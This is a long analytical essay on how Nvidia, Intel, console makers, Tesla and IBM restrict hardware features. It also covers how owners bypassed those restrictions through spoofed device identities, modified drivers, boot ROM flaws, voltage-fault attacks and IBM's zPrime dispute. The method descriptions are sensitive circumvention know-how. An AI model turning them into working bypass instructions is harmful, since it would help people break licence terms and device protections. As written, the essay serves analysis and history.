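Nvidia's 2024 licensing guide lists some uses as "EULA only", meaning that the end-user licence agreement requires a licence but no technical check enforces this. These uses include ordinary office applications on a card dedicated to one virtual machine or on a server with no virtual machines, as well as two older sharing methods from Microsoft and VMware. The machine never borrows a licence for these uses, but Nvidia's status tool still shows the product as licensed.

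The software only partly enforces licensing for streamed applications on a shared card. Every simultaneous user needs a licence costing $10 a year, but the software checks for only one. If 30 people use such a machine at once, only the licence agreement requires the other 29 licences, worth $290 a year. Nvidia may have decided that checking them was not worth the trouble.

Under the $10 licence, a Windows machine with a whole recent card to itself can use only one display, at 1280 × 1024, the resolution of an old office monitor. The workstation licence allows up to four displays at much higher resolutions. Nvidia therefore doesn't need to check what kind of work people do. An engineer could run design software under the $10 licence, but only on a single low-resolution display.

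### The 2021 bypass

Notebookcheck's *Hack allows unlocking GPU virtualization functionality on consumer NVIDIA cards* reported on 12 April 2021 a modification that targeted the restriction on card models. The host driver used the card's reported identity to decide whether to allow sharing. That identity passed through software the owner controlled, so the owner could replace it with an approved card's identity before the driver checked it.

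The trick worked only when the gaming card used the same die as an approved card, presumably because the driver would otherwise have tried to manage a chip with a different design. Nvidia sold the same die in many products, which made this class break possible.

It worked only on Linux hosts, although the virtual machines could run Windows. Tom's Hardware called it useless for most users because it did not work with Windows or VMware on the host. It also did not remove the other restriction, so by itself it would not have stopped an unlicensed machine from slowing down after 20 minutes.

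The timing suggests that nobody had tried very hard to bypass the check before. It lasted almost five years on Nvidia's Pascal gaming cards, which went on sale in May 2016, and about two and a half years on its Turing cards, which went on sale in September 2018. Yet both news sites described the modification as fairly simple. The mining limiter on the RTX 3060 was supposed to be much harder to remove, but miners wanted it gone and had a working bypass within 18 days.

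### Why the bypass did not carry over to newer cards

Sources disagree about whether the bypass worked on Ampere, the generation after Turing. Notebookcheck and Tom's Hardware both list GA102, the Ampere die in the RTX 3080 and 3090, among the supported chips. But a copy of the project's description, GitHub's *vgpu_unlock*, states that it worked on most Maxwell, Pascal and Turing cards, that nobody had tested it on Volta and that Ampere support was still "a work in progress". The developers' more cautious account is more credible. The news sites may have mistaken a list of chips the program recognised for a list of chips it worked on.

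No reliable report of success on an Ampere gaming card seems to have followed. The likely reason is that Ampere cards rely on SR-IOV, a hardware feature that makes one device appear to the computer as several, whereas on earlier generations the host driver did most of the dividing. Proxmox, which makes software for running virtual machines, tells vGPU users to enable SR-IOV but notes that cards older than Ampere may not need it. A false identity may make the driver attempt sharing, but it can't switch on a feature that is disabled on the card.

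In *Does mobile version of A5000 support vGPU?*, one owner describes running into this problem when trying to enable SR-IOV on a laptop version of the A5000, a professional Ampere card that does not support vGPU. Nvidia's utility for changing the card's mode warned that it would update the firmware on the board, then rejected the model. The utility runs on the host, so its refusal does not prove that the chip lacks the feature. Another user asked on Nvidia's forum whether hardware or locked firmware prevented sharing on the RTX 3090, but the question went unanswered. It is therefore unclear whether Nvidia uses fuses, firmware or both to keep SR-IOV off.

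The common explanation that Nvidia moved the function into on-card firmware as well as hardware is probably wrong about the firmware for Ampere, at least if it refers to the management processor that takes over tasks from the driver. Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Software R510 for Ubuntu Release Notes* show that release 14 supported this processor only when one machine had the whole card or there were no virtual machines, and only with one product. Customers with other vGPU products had to turn it off. Ampere cards were already being shared without the processor, so its firmware cannot have stopped the bypass. Nvidia added support for the processor in shared use with release 15.1 for the next generation, Ada Lovelace, where it may be a further obstacle.

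Nvidia launched Ampere in 2020, before the bypass appeared, so it did not adopt SR-IOV in response. SR-IOV can also keep users better separated from one another, which is reason enough to adopt it. Protecting Nvidia's product segmentation seems to have been a side effect.

### The cap on video encoding sessions

Nvidia's GPUs contain encoders, circuits that compress video for streaming or recording. For years, the driver limited how many videos a gaming card could encode at once, even if the encoders had spare capacity. The cap was originally two. When Nvidia first raised it, to three, Techgage noted that modified drivers without a cap already existed.

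The bypass later became easy to use. TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #NVENC* shows that a utility for installing Nvidia drivers offered an option to remove the cap, and eventually stopped labelling it experimental. One commenter on Tom's Hardware pointed out that owners have to remove the cap again after every driver update.

Nvidia kept raising the cap without abolishing it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Lifts Some Video Encoding Limitations from Consumer GPUs* describes the 2023 increase from three to five, which applied to dozens of models from roughly the previous eight years. The cap rose to eight in January 2024, according to the forum thread *nvidia geforce gpus now support up to 8 concurrent encoding sessions* (2024). In December 2025 vMix tested an RTX 5070 and confirmed a rise to twelve (*NVIDIA GeForce GPUs now support up to 12 NVENC hardware encodes*, 2025). Nvidia was able to raise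 the cap on cards people already owned, which shows that the hardware did not impose the earlier limits.

The formula used for the earlier restrictions, (B − R) / (F − R), also works for sessions. Tom's Hardware reports that professional cards with the same silicon could handle 11 to 17 sessions, depending on the hardware and the video quality. For a gaming card that started with a cap of three, Nvidia's increases gave back the following share of the blocked sessions:

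| New cap | If the chip can handle 11 | If the chip can handle 17 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 14% |
| 8 | 63% | 36% |
| 12 | 100% | 64% |

Nvidia has not said why it raised the session cap. Some users concluded that it gave in because it could not beat the modified drivers, which is possible. A commenter on the 2023 article suggested another reason, competition from Intel's cheaper cards, which had no such cap. Ordinary customers also needed more sessions than before. Another commenter explained that streaming and recording a game takes two, while a Windows recording feature often occupies a third. The modified drivers may have made the cap less useful to Nvidia, but they can't explain why it waited years before each increase.

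The RTX 4090 has another encoding restriction that these modified drivers did not remove. Its AD102 die contains three encoders, but only two are active, whereas all three work on Nvidia's professional RTX 6000 Ada. Removing the session cap only lets more videos share the two active encoders.

### Direct transfer between RTX 4090 cards

Two GPUs working on one AI model can exchange results by direct (peer-to-peer) transfer, in which one card reads or writes the other's memory over the PCIe connection. Without it, the data has to go through the computer's main memory, which takes longer. The RTX 20 series was the last gaming generation to support direct transfer, according to a reader's summary in the Tom's Hardware thread *Nvidia Confirms GeForce Cards Lack P2P, Pushing Expensive Pro Cards*.

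The limit on the RTX 4090 first appeared as a fault. Early drivers reported that the card could do direct transfers, so programs attempted them and hung or produced corrupted data. In *Standard nVidia CUDA tests fail with dual RTX 4090 Linux box*, Nvidia replied that the card did not support the feature and that future drivers would report this correctly. A reply in the PyTorch forum thread *RTX 4090 2way cannot train model; it stuck* explains that the corrected driver prevented the hangs but did not enable the transfers.

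The RTX 4090 could make direct transfers with different software. Nvidia publishes the source code for part of its Linux driver, and tinygrad, a small AI company, released a modified version that made these transfers work. By the end of April 2024, about 18 months after the card went on sale, a user in the same Nvidia thread had switched to tinygrad's version. This was another class break, because anyone with suitable cards and a Linux computer could install the modified driver.

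Nvidia kept the restriction for the next generation. In *P2P issue using two RTX 5090 GPUs*, its support staff replied that the RTX 50 series did not support direct transfer between GPUs and that customers who wanted it should look at professional and data-centre cards. A modified driver gets around this on the RTX 5090 too. Nvidia seems to have made no serious effort to stop such drivers, perhaps because few of its customers own several gaming cards and fewer still would replace the driver.

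The bypass may also bring little benefit for many jobs. *Dual RTX 5090 TP=2*, a post by an owner of two of these cards, reports an average gain of only 2.7 percent when running a language model across both. A similar gain, about 2.6 percent, would result if the cards spent 5 percent of their time exchanging data and direct transfer halved that. The post also mentions public reports of 10 to 30 percent, but those users had changed other things at the same time. A single run on one pair of cards doesn't settle the question, and jobs that exchange more data should gain more.

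### How long a check on the owner's machine lasts

After the vGPU bypass, Casas wrote in *A Simple Mod Unlocks GPU Virtualization On NVIDIA GeForce Graphics Cards* that "any limit NVIDIA places on its products won't last very long". It is easier to defend the narrower claim that a check on a machine the user administers lasts only until someone makes the effort to remove it.

An administrator can change both the driver that performs the check and the information it receives. If the operating system does not load altered drivers, the administrator can usually change that setting or use another operating system. The only firm obstacle is a check outside the software the administrator controls, such as one in the card that stops it from working with an altered driver.

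| Restriction | Public bypass | What the owner changed | What Nvidia did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing gaming cards | April 2021 | The identity reported to the driver | Kept the restriction; newer cards rely on SR-IOV |
| Video encoding cap | Before the cap rose from two to three | The driver | Raised the cap in steps to twelve |
| Direct transfer on the RTX 4090 | By April 2024 | The driver | Kept the restriction on the RTX 50 series |

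In all three cases, changing software on the host was enough, without a stolen key or any change to the card. By contrast, most bypasses of the mining limiter, which the card and driver enforced together, left the limiter in place.

These three restrictions are not a fair sample, though. People hear about a driver limit when someone removes it, and a limit that nobody minds gets no press coverage. The claim may also be true by definition, since if a check survives, one can always say that nobody cared enough to remove it. It can be tested only where people clearly wanted a capability and had already removed a similar restriction.

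Sharing on Ampere gaming cards is such a case. Hobbyists had a method for older cards and were working on one for Ampere, but they don't seem to have succeeded by changing the host alone. The AD102's third encoder may be another case. Both restrictions probably depend on the state of the card, so they don't contradict the claim, but they show how narrow it is. An owner may notice a restriction in the driver even when something else enforces it. Firmware that the card itself verifies is harder to replace, for reasons the next section examines.

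The claim also depends on who the administrator is. A customer who rents a virtual machine from a cloud company controls the software inside it but not the host. The customer could tamper with the licence check in that machine, but could not use the 2021 bypass, which required control of the host. The cloud company could use it, so the host check works only as long as the company is willing to obey Nvidia's terms.

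### Why companies still paid

A bypass would make more sense for a hobbyist than for a large company. Suppose a hobbyist wants to run three virtual workstations on a $700 gaming card. At $250 each, the licences would cost $750 a year, more than the card, and the hobbyist may enjoy spending a few evenings on a bypass. For a company whose designers each cost $100,000 a year to employ, a licence adds only 0.25 percent to that cost. If each designer lost one extra working day a year to problems with an unsupported system, the lost time would be worth more than the licence.

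Besides permission to use the software, Nvidia's paid subscription includes security patches, new versions and access to its support engineers. Nvidia does not support or recommend unapproved cards for commercial or educational use, even when one virtual machine has the whole card. A company with a modified driver would have to test every update itself, and the makers of its design software might refuse to help if something went wrong. Many companies also ran VMware, where the 2021 bypass did not work.

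The largest customers could save the most by bypassing the licence checks. A company with 10,000 workstation users would pay $2.5 million a year at the suggested price, enough to hire several engineers to maintain a bypass. But many employees and contractors would know about it, and any of them could report it to Nvidia, whose goodwill the company probably needs. A recent Nvidia software licence agreement also requires customers who provide the software to their own users to help investigate suspected breaches by those users (Nvidia, 2026, excerpt).

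Nobody has published figures on how many companies used vGPU without paying, so this explanation rests mostly on incentives. Nvidia's choices give it some support. The company could have added a check for each user of streamed applications, but a later edition of its *Client Licensing User Guide* shows that it still relied on the agreement for most of them. Nvidia seems to expect enough businesses to pay without a check, at least at $10 a user.

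## Signed firmware as a lock: graphics cards, game consoles and cars

Owners can replace a driver, but a chip that checks its own firmware runs only what the maker has signed. Nvidia, the console makers and Tesla all use signed firmware to restrict what their hardware runs, with very different results. Hackers bypassed the Nintendo Switch's protection in under 14 months, while the original Xbox One's boot code went unbroken for more than 12 years.

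### How a boot chain works

*Jailbreaking an Electric Vehicle in 2023* (Werling, Kühnapfel and colleagues, 2023) traces the whole start-up sequence of the computer behind a recent Tesla's touchscreen. A small security processor inside the AMD chip starts first, using read-only code called the boot ROM. This code reads AMD's public key from a memory chip on the board and compares it with a stored hash. If the two match, it uses the key to check the first loader. That loader checks the start-up firmware, which checks Tesla's own loader. Tesla's loader checks the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the kernel checks the system's files as it reads them.

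The researchers wanted to change one of those files to give themselves administrator access. The kernel would have rejected the altered file, so they would have had to alter the kernel too. Tesla's loader would then have rejected the altered kernel, and so on back to the boot ROM, which nobody can alter. An attacker therefore needs a mistake somewhere in the chain, and an earlier mistake gives control of more of the chain.

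| Where the flaw is | What an attacker gains | Can the maker repair units already sold? |
|---|---|---|
| Boot ROM | Everything that starts later, and often the chip's secret keys | No |
| First loader | The start-up firmware and everything after it | Yes, by an update |
| Start-up firmware or Tesla's loader | The operating system | Yes, by an update |
| Kernel | Programs, files and any settings the kernel can change | Yes, by an update |
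| An ordinary program | What that program may do, unless the kernel also has a flaw | Yes, by an update |

In 2019 researchers found a memory error in the first loader on AMD's chips, and AMD fixed it with firmware updates. In 2020 they found a similar error in the boot ROM, which AMD could correct only in chips it had not yet made. According to Werling and colleagues, those included the chips for Tesla.

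### Rollback to older firmware

An update fixes a flaw permanently only if the chip also rejects the earlier version, which still has a valid signature. Going back to older, more permissive firmware is called rollback.

Makers can prevent rollback with fuses. According to University of Arizona slides, the Xbox 360, Microsoft's 2005 console, had 768 fuses, mainly to stop owners from reinstalling old system software. Each kernel update blew some of them, and the console used the resulting value when it checked firmware, so older versions no longer matched. Attackers still downgraded some consoles with a timing attack, which works out a secret value from how long a check takes. Fuses also stop honest owners from returning to an earlier version if an update causes problems.

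#### AVX-512 on Intel's 12th-generation chips

Intel's 12th-generation desktop processors, which went on sale in November 2021, had much weaker protection against rollback. They combine fast cores with smaller, more efficient ones. Only the fast cores contain circuits for AVX-512, instructions that handle 512 bits at a time. AnandTech's *The Intel 12th Gen Core i9-12900K Review* explains that Intel disabled AVX-512 so that every program could run on every core. Intel said no processor in the range would support it, even with the small cores switched off.

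But the circuits still worked, and some motherboard makers let owners use them after disabling the small cores. AnandTech's testers found one such board in time for their launch review, so the restriction could be bypassed from the first day.

Intel responded with new microcode, which is low-level code that the motherboard's firmware or the operating system loads into the processor each time the computer starts. Tom's Hardware's *Intel BIOS Updates Officially Disable Alder Lake's AVX-512 Capabilities* reports a test in which AVX-512 was no longer available after a motherboard firmware update. But the processor still accepted the older microcode. According to TechSpot's *Intel is reportedly disabling AVX-512 instruction set on Alder Lake CPUs*, owners copied the older version into newer motherboard firmware. Guru3D reported that the board maker MSI then released firmware with a menu for choosing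 the microcode version.

Intel finally disabled AVX-512 in the hardware of its Alder Lake chips. Fudzilla's *Intel fuses off AVX-512 on Alder Lake products* (2022) reported the decision on 7 March, four months after the launch. In *Is AVX-512 Fused Off on Alder Lake Client Products?*, Intel confirmed that certain early desktop chips did not have the fuse set. Their owners could keep AVX-512 only by avoiding newer microcode. In June 2022 a Linux user complained in Launchpad's *intel-microcode update disables AVX-512 on Alder Lake* (2022) that an ordinary system update had removed it, and asked for a way to block the update.

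Intel's stated reason explains why AVX-512 was off by default, but it explains less well why Intel also blocked it for owners who had already disabled the small cores. TechSpot suggested that Intel may have wanted people who needed AVX-512 to buy workstation or server processors, which would make this product segmentation. To use the bypass, an owner of the top model had to disable half of its sixteen cores.

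### Nvidia's card firmware

Until 2014, owners could edit the firmware on a GeForce card, usually to raise its power limit or clock speed. Nvidia began requiring signed firmware with the GeForce 900 series, which came out that September. Almost nine years later, on 21 August 2023, TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA BIOS Signature Lock Broken* (2023) reported that two hobbyists had independently written programs that got around the requirement.

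The programs only partly defeated the signature check. OSnews noted that altered firmware worked only on cards up to the RTX 20 series, which was already two generations old. It isn't clear which mistake allowed this. On newer cards, owners could still install unaltered firmware from a different model, because the programs also bypassed a separate check that the firmware matched the card's manufacturer and model.

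Nvidia signs firmware for many cards, but its signature does not tie a file to one of them. An owner could therefore install another model's genuine firmware, with a higher power limit, without breaking the signature check. Intel's activation licences avoid this weakness because each one is tied to a single processor.

For most owners, the programs offered a modest gain in speed, and Jon Peddie Research warned that using them would void the warranty. The small gain and the warranty risk may help explain why the lock lasted so long. The lock also inconvenienced people who had no interest in raising limits. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's GeForce GPU BIOS Signature Lock Finally Defeated By New Modding Tools* points out that Nvidia's encrypted firmware left the independent open-source Linux driver with poor support for every series after the GeForce 700.

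No widely known program seems to let later gaming cards run altered firmware, although researchers gained control of signed code on the GA100 die in 2026.

### The Nintendo Switch and its boot ROM

The Nintendo Switch went on sale in March 2017, built around the Tegra X1, a chip that Nvidia also sold for other devices. In April 2018 Kate Temkin, who worked with the hobbyist developer group ReSwitched, published a flaw in the chip's boot ROM. Silicon Republic's *Researcher finds ‘unpatchable’ vulnerability in Nintendo Switch consoles* (2018) reported that it affected every Switch then available.

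The mistake was in the code for a recovery mode, which lets a technician load software onto a device that no longer starts. As in the CMP 170HX's firmware, the code copied data into a fixed-size space without properly limiting its length. Temkin explains in *Vulnerability Disclosure* that an attacker could run any code before the chip had locked away its secrets. The attacker could then read keys stored in the fuses and bypass every later signature check. The attack worked regardless of the software installed on the console, because none of it had started yet.

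According to Cyber Defense Magazine, Temkin wrote that the factory could make small corrections to the boot ROM, but nobody could once a device had left. Nvidia and Nintendo could therefore protect new consoles but not the ones people already owned. The flaw was close to a pure class break, although exploiting it required physical access to each console and had to be repeated after every cold start. It required no skilled work on the circuit board. SecurityWeek reported that other groups probably had the same exploit, so the flaw may not have been especially hard to find.

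#### A repairable flaw in the Switch 2

The Switch 2, released in June 2025, was broken in a very different way. On 22 October 2026 the researcher Sammy Hajhamid published a method for running unapproved software on it, developed with help from OpenAI's coding system Codex. The method started from a programming app sold in Nintendo's shop and used a flaw in the operating system to escape the app's limits. *Switch 2 Supposedly Jailbroken Via Software-Only Exploit* (Doolan, 2026) reports that the effect ended when the owner switched the console off.

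Nintendo withdrew the app and closed the operating-system flaw with an update on 10 November, 19 days after publication. Owners who stayed on the old version could keep using the exploit. The 2018 flaw still works on every early Switch, regardless of updates.

### The Xbox One

Microsoft released the Xbox One in November 2013. Tony Chen, one of its security architects, had started work on preventing piracy and cheating in 2011 (Microsoft, *Tony Chen*). In his 2019 talk *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, Chen said that hackers had modified every earlier game console to run pirated games, but that nobody had yet done so with the Xbox One.

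Chen's team treated the console's owner as the attacker. According to 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), the team trusted only the main chip, because an owner could replace or imitate anything connected to it, including the disc drive and the memory. Microsoft wanted an attack on a console to cost more than ten games, or about $600, so that piracy would not pay. Keys were available only at the stage of start-up that needed them, and fuses prevented rollback. 3mdeb also mentions a group that bought several consoles and removed the chip's layers one by one to study it, but this does not seem to have led to a bypass that ordinary owners could use.

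Microsoft also prepared for attackers to break some of its software. According to the abstract of Markus Gaasedelen's talk *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), every layer above the boot ROM had its own protection, and the keys changed between versions, so someone who broke one version could not use it to decrypt or run the next. The boot ROM was the only layer Microsoft could not patch, so it kept the ROM very small and added defences against fault injection, such as random delays that make a fault hard to time.

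Gaasedelen presented the first public break of that code in March 2026, more than 12 years after the launch. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* describes two brief drops in the supply voltage during one start-up. The first made the chip skip the step that separates protected memory from the rest. The second disrupted the chip while it was copying the attacker's data, so it began to run that data as a program. The attacker's code took control before the signature checks, which were sound, could run.

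Each fault succeeded about one time in 100, so both succeeded together about one time in 10,000. If a fully adjusted setup could restart the console once a second, success would take just under three hours on average, and in one case in a hundred it would take about 13 hours or more. Finding the right timing beforehand took millions of trials. A fault in the boot ROM changes nothing permanently, so an owner would presumably have to repeat the procedure at each start.

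Microsoft cannot repair the affected consoles, but the attack works only on early hardware, and TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* describes it as impractical for widespread use. *Hardening With Hardware* (Weston, 2018) lists protection against such faults as a feature of the Xbox One X, released in 2017. As of 2026, a skilled person with the right equipment can break the original Xbox One's security, but no comparable attack on later versions is publicly known.

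### Tesla's paid features

Tesla sells some features as software upgrades, although the hardware is already in the car. Werling and colleagues set out to switch on rear seat heaters without paying. They attacked the AMD-based media computer, which Tesla had begun to install in 2021, and presented their results in August 2023.

AMD had already fixed the known memory error in this chip's boot ROM, so the researchers used a voltage fault, timed for when the boot ROM compares the public key with its stored hash. If the fault succeeded, the chip accepted the researchers' own key, and every later stage could then run software they had signed or altered. The parts were cheap and widely available, but someone had to open the computer and connect wires to its board.

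The altered software disappeared at the next restart, and the researchers would have had to repeat the fault to restore it. Tesla was relieved to hear this, according to their slides. But the car's list of permitted features was stored in a different component, the gateway, and survived a restart. A temporary fault could therefore have a lasting effect, as it did with the fuses on the GA100.

This worked for the seat heaters only because the gateway in the test car accepted changes to that setting without a signature. Tesla told the researchers that it had required one since software release 2022.44. On a car with that release, an attacker who controls the media computer would also need a flaw in the gateway. Tesla could not repair the AMD chip, but it could limit what an attacker could do with the flaw by leaving the decision to the gateway, which the flaw did not affect.

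Werling and colleagues concluded that locking hardware features behind software gives people more reason to hack a product. As with graphics cards, these people own the product and do not want the flaws they exploit to be fixed.

### Why some consoles last so long

Console locks have a mixed record, despite their reputation for strength. The Switch was cracked faster than Nvidia's card firmware, and Chen says every console before the Xbox One's generation was eventually cracked. Several explanations could account for the locks that did last.

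Console makers invest heavily in security because they often sell the hardware below cost and earn their profit from games, so piracy threatens their whole business. They can also spread the cost of a custom chip over millions of units. The Xbox One and the Switch suggest that this investment helps. Microsoft worked with AMD on a chip designed to resist attacks by the console's owner, while Nintendo relied on Nvidia's general-purpose chip and inherited its flaw. Sony's experience with the PlayStation 5 shows that investment isn't sufficient, though.

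**Online services.** A console maker can ban modified consoles from its online services or refuse to connect those with old firmware. This does little to delay the first break, but it reduces the share of owners who use the break. In *The Jailbreak Floodgates Are Opening for Sony's Playstation*, Hawking (2026) explains that exploits usually took months to find and worked only on old firmware, so owners had to avoid updating and wait. Graphics cards have no equivalent online service, so miners could decline Nvidia's new drivers.

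Sony lost some of that advantage in autumn 2026. An exploit released in late September worked on firmware up to version 13.60, which was only about two months old. *There's Only One Way the PS5 Jailbreak Wars Can End* (Barr, 2026) reports that Sony then required newer firmware for online features. By 3 December, Sony had released its fourth update in six weeks, according to VGC's *Sony updates PS5 firmware for the fourth time in six weeks* (2026). Hawking wondered whether AI coding assistants had sped up the attacks but had no direct evidence for the PlayStation. For the Switch 2, Hajhamid named Codex as a collaborator. If such help becomes routine, the lifespans of older locks will be a poor basis for predicting those of new ones.

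Some people attack a console because they want to run their own programs, not pirated games. XboxDevWiki's *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System* argues that Sony's official support for Linux on the PlayStation 2 kept these people from attacking it, which gave Sony more time. They attacked the first Xbox instead, and it was broken before its rivals. The article also allows that the Xbox may just have had the weakest security. The Switch fits the explanation fairly well, since it had no official way for hobbyists to run their own programs and hobbyist developers published the flaw. The Xbox One did have an official way, a developer mode. Barr (2026) reports in *In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles* that Microsoft went further in October 2026 and set up a division that openly courts modders, but it is too early to see an effect.

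Nintendo fixed later Switch units at the factory, and Microsoft added protection against voltage faults to the Xbox One X. Such revisions limit how many units a flaw affects, but they don't explain why nobody broke the original Xbox One's security for 12 years.

**Lack of interest.** *The 'Unhackable' Xbox One Finally Got Hacked* (2026), an opinion piece, praises the console's design but argues that its best defence was that few people cared enough to spend months on it. Many of its games were also available on PC, which would have reduced the reward for breaking it. Intel's activation licences present the same difficulty, but it is less severe for the Xbox One because the console's reputation made breaking it attractive to researchers.

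The Xbox One had a custom chip, an online service, a developer mode and relatively little demand for piracy, so its record alone is not enough to tell how much each of these mattered. Investment in the boot ROM probably mattered a great deal, since the eventual attack had to defeat several defences that the Switch lacked. Online services better explain why most console owners never use a bypass once one exists.

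### Locks that need work on every unit

An expert with the hardware on a workbench can break the locks on the original Xbox One and Tesla's media computer, unlike locks that nobody has publicly broken. The Switch's flaw took little work to exploit once someone had found it.

| Lock | Time to first public bypass | Work needed on each unit |
|---|---|---|
| AVX-512 on early 12th-generation chips | None; available at launch | A change of motherboard firmware or settings |
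| Nintendo Switch boot ROM | Under 14 months | Physical access at each cold start, but little skill |
| Tesla's AMD-based media computer | About 2 years | Wiring and a voltage fault; repeated after a restart to regain control |
| Nvidia card firmware, GeForce 900 to RTX 20 series | Almost 9 years | Installing new firmware |
| Original Xbox One boot ROM | More than 12 years | Wiring, special equipment and thousands of attempts |
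| AVX-512 on chips with the fuse set | None known | Unknown |
| Tesla's signed seat-heater setting | None known | Unknown |

The last two rows are weak evidence because, as with Intel's unbroken licences, people had little incentive to break the restrictions. Those who wanted AVX-512 could buy a different processor, and few car owners would spend weeks trying to unlock a seat heater.

A bypass that takes a lot of work on each unit can also help attackers find an easier one. A researcher who controls one console's boot ROM can decrypt its firmware and search it for mistakes that software alone could exploit on every unit. Microsoft's changing keys were meant to limit this damage. An attacker who extracts a secret shared by all units, or steals the maker's signing key, may be able to unlock all of them.

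## Restrictions held by contract: IBM's specialty processors

IBM's mainframes, the large computers that many banks and other big companies use to process transactions, contain two kinds of processor that are nearly identical inside. One kind runs any program and carries high software fees. The other costs far less but may run only work that IBM has approved. In 2009 Neon Enterprise Software, a small Texas company, began selling zPrime, a program that moved ordinary work to the cheaper processors and could save a large customer millions of dollars a year. IBM's software failed to stop zPrime, but IBM used its contracts and lawyers to force it off the market two years later.

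### Nearly the same processor at two prices

A mainframe's general processors are called central processors. A mainframe processor could cost $700,000, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas in *Neon Enterprise Software, LLC v. International Business Machines Corporation*. Customers bought these processors and then paid a monthly fee that rose with the amount of work running on them (Burt, 2010, *IBM Strikes Back at Neon*).

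IBM added cheaper "specialty engines" to attract newer kinds of work. The Register's *Neon sues IBM over 'anticompetitive' mainframe tactics* (2009) lists three: one for Linux (2000), the zAAP for Java and XML programs (2004) and the zIIP for some database work (2006). The zAAP and zIIP cost roughly a quarter as much as a central processor, according to The Register's *Neon updates zPrime mainframe accelerator*, and work on them incurred no metered charges for system software.

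The zIIP could run the programs that the restriction kept off it. *Enabling Use of the zIIP Specialty Engine*, by the software company TIBCO, calls the zIIP "a restricted version of a Central Processor". IBM's rules now let a zIIP run any program for up to an hour while a recent mainframe starts up, so that the system recovers faster.

This product segmentation was unusual because an IBM customer often had both versions of the processor in one machine, whereas Nvidia sells its gaming and data-centre cards mostly to different people. To get around the restriction, the IBM customer only had to move work from the general-purpose processor to the specialty one.

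### How IBM kept ordinary work off the cheap engines

The mainframe's operating system, z/OS, assigns each piece of work to a processor. In its guide to the z9 mainframe, IBM wrote that the zIIP would "accept eligible work from z/OS". IBM's own programs could send part of their work there, and other software companies could license an interface from IBM to do the same.

IBM also limited how much eligible work a zIIP could process. After the Neon case, IBM (2012) published a table of permitted uses that allows a zIIP to process up to 60 percent of one type of database request and up to 80 percent of certain long-running queries. The processor seems to have been unable to distinguish permitted work from forbidden work, so the limit depended on the software that distributed the work.

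IBM also had a customer agreement, but in 2009 it was unclear whether this restricted how customers could use the engines. Neon pointed out that IBM's contracts explicitly limited the Linux engine to Linux and similar systems, and argued that they set no such limit for the zIIP and zAAP. Silicon UK's *IBM Tries To Stall Neon's zPrime Mainframe Booster* quoted Foss, a critic of IBM's position, who noted that many customers had been renewing generic agreements since the 1980s, long before specialty engines existed.

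IBM's December 2003 terms for another line of servers were clearer. They banned customers from circumventing limits on built-in capacity, including limits on particular programming languages or applications. A customer who exceeded the limits owed IBM the full list price of unrestricted use.

### What zPrime did and who wanted it

Neon launched zPrime in June 2009. *NEON Settles Mainframe Software Lawsuit with IBM* (Taft, 2011) quotes the company's claim that it could save customers "20 percent or more" of their annual mainframe hardware and software costs. *Neon Software CEO rejects IBM warnings on mainframe licensing issues* (Fontecchio, 2009) reports that one test customer expected to save $10 million a year, mostly on software.

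zPrime bypassed the check in the system software. It ran ordinary work on the specialty engines without using IBM's licensed interface, so the limits built into that interface did not apply. Early versions relied on "exits", points at which z/OS lets other programs intervene. The Register reported that IBM could not disable these without also shutting down many legitimate applications. By June 2010 zPrime no longer needed the exits. Neon said the new version could move to the specialty engines up to 90 percent of the work done under CICS, IBM's widely used transaction software, and virtually all work for IBM's DB2 database. Customers did not have to change their own programs.

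Neon estimated how much a customer would save over two years and charged 10 to 20 percent of that amount each year. A customer saving $10 million a year would have paid Neon $2 million to $4 million a year.

By November 2009, five months after the launch, Neon reported that 14 customers were using zPrime for real work, 50 had tested it and another 200 were waiting to evaluate it. Neon also said that about 1,500 mainframe sites had contacted it, and estimated that there were 6,000 to 7,000 mainframe customers worldwide. If each enquiry came from a different customer, more than a fifth of the market had shown interest. These are Neon's own figures, but IBM's reaction suggests that it took the threat seriously.

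### IBM's warnings and the two lawsuits

IBM first wrote to customers on 10 July 2009. In the letter, quoted by Fontecchio, IBM warned that the special pricing for zIIPs and zAAPs would not apply to engines running unapproved work, but it did not directly accuse anyone of breaking a contract. Willhoit (2009), in *Violation vs. Exploitation*, reports that in a firmer second letter IBM said that interfering with the system software to run other work on the engines breached its agreements. Willhoit's company sold mainframe software that used IBM's licensed interface, and was keen to tell customers that it had nothing to do with Neon.

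On 14 December 2009 Neon sued IBM in Texas. It asked the court to declare that IBM's contracts did not limit what the engines could run and to award damages for lost sales. IBM countersued on 27 January 2010, alleging that zPrime infringed its copyrights and induced customers to break their contracts. It also invoked the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law against bypassing technical protections. IBM asked for an injunction to stop sales of zPrime but had not obtained one by June 2010.

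Neon presented the case as one about competition. Its customers had decades of programs that ran only on IBM mainframes, so they could not switch to another vendor when IBM threatened them. *Neon Amends IBM Mainframe Complaint* (Burt, 2010) reports that Neon listed at least nine such threats and named FedEx and Experian among the companies that had backed away from Neon. Neon also accused IBM of trying to restrict the use of processors it had already sold without restrictions.

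IBM replied that it had invested billions of dollars in the mainframe and was entitled to protect that investment. It compared zPrime to tampering with an electricity meter, and Neon to a technician who rigs a cable box so customers can watch premium channels for free. The comparisons are imperfect, since the customer had bought the processor and running more work on it cost IBM little. But IBM had sold the processor at a quarter of the usual price because it expected the customer to use it for only some kinds of work.

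Neon's argument about dependence was stronger than its argument about the contract, and it would have mattered even if the contract was clear. Nobody seems to have ruled on it. According to Burt (2011), in *Neon, TurboHercules, T3 Drop EU Complaints Against IBM*, Neon also complained to the European Union but dropped the complaint after settling with IBM, and two other companies with similar grievances dropped theirs too.

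### The court's reading and the settlement

By May 2011 IBM had dropped its copyright and DMCA claims and was relying on contract law. Neon owned a mainframe and so had signed IBM's customer agreement, which banned reverse assembly, the conversion of a program's machine code back into human-readable instructions. Neon argued that federal copyright law allowed reverse assembly whatever the contract said. On 24 May Judge Andrew Austin of the Texas court ruled that exceptions in copyright law are no defence to a claim for breach of contract. He also refused to void the agreement as unfairly one-sided, since both companies were sophisticated businesses.

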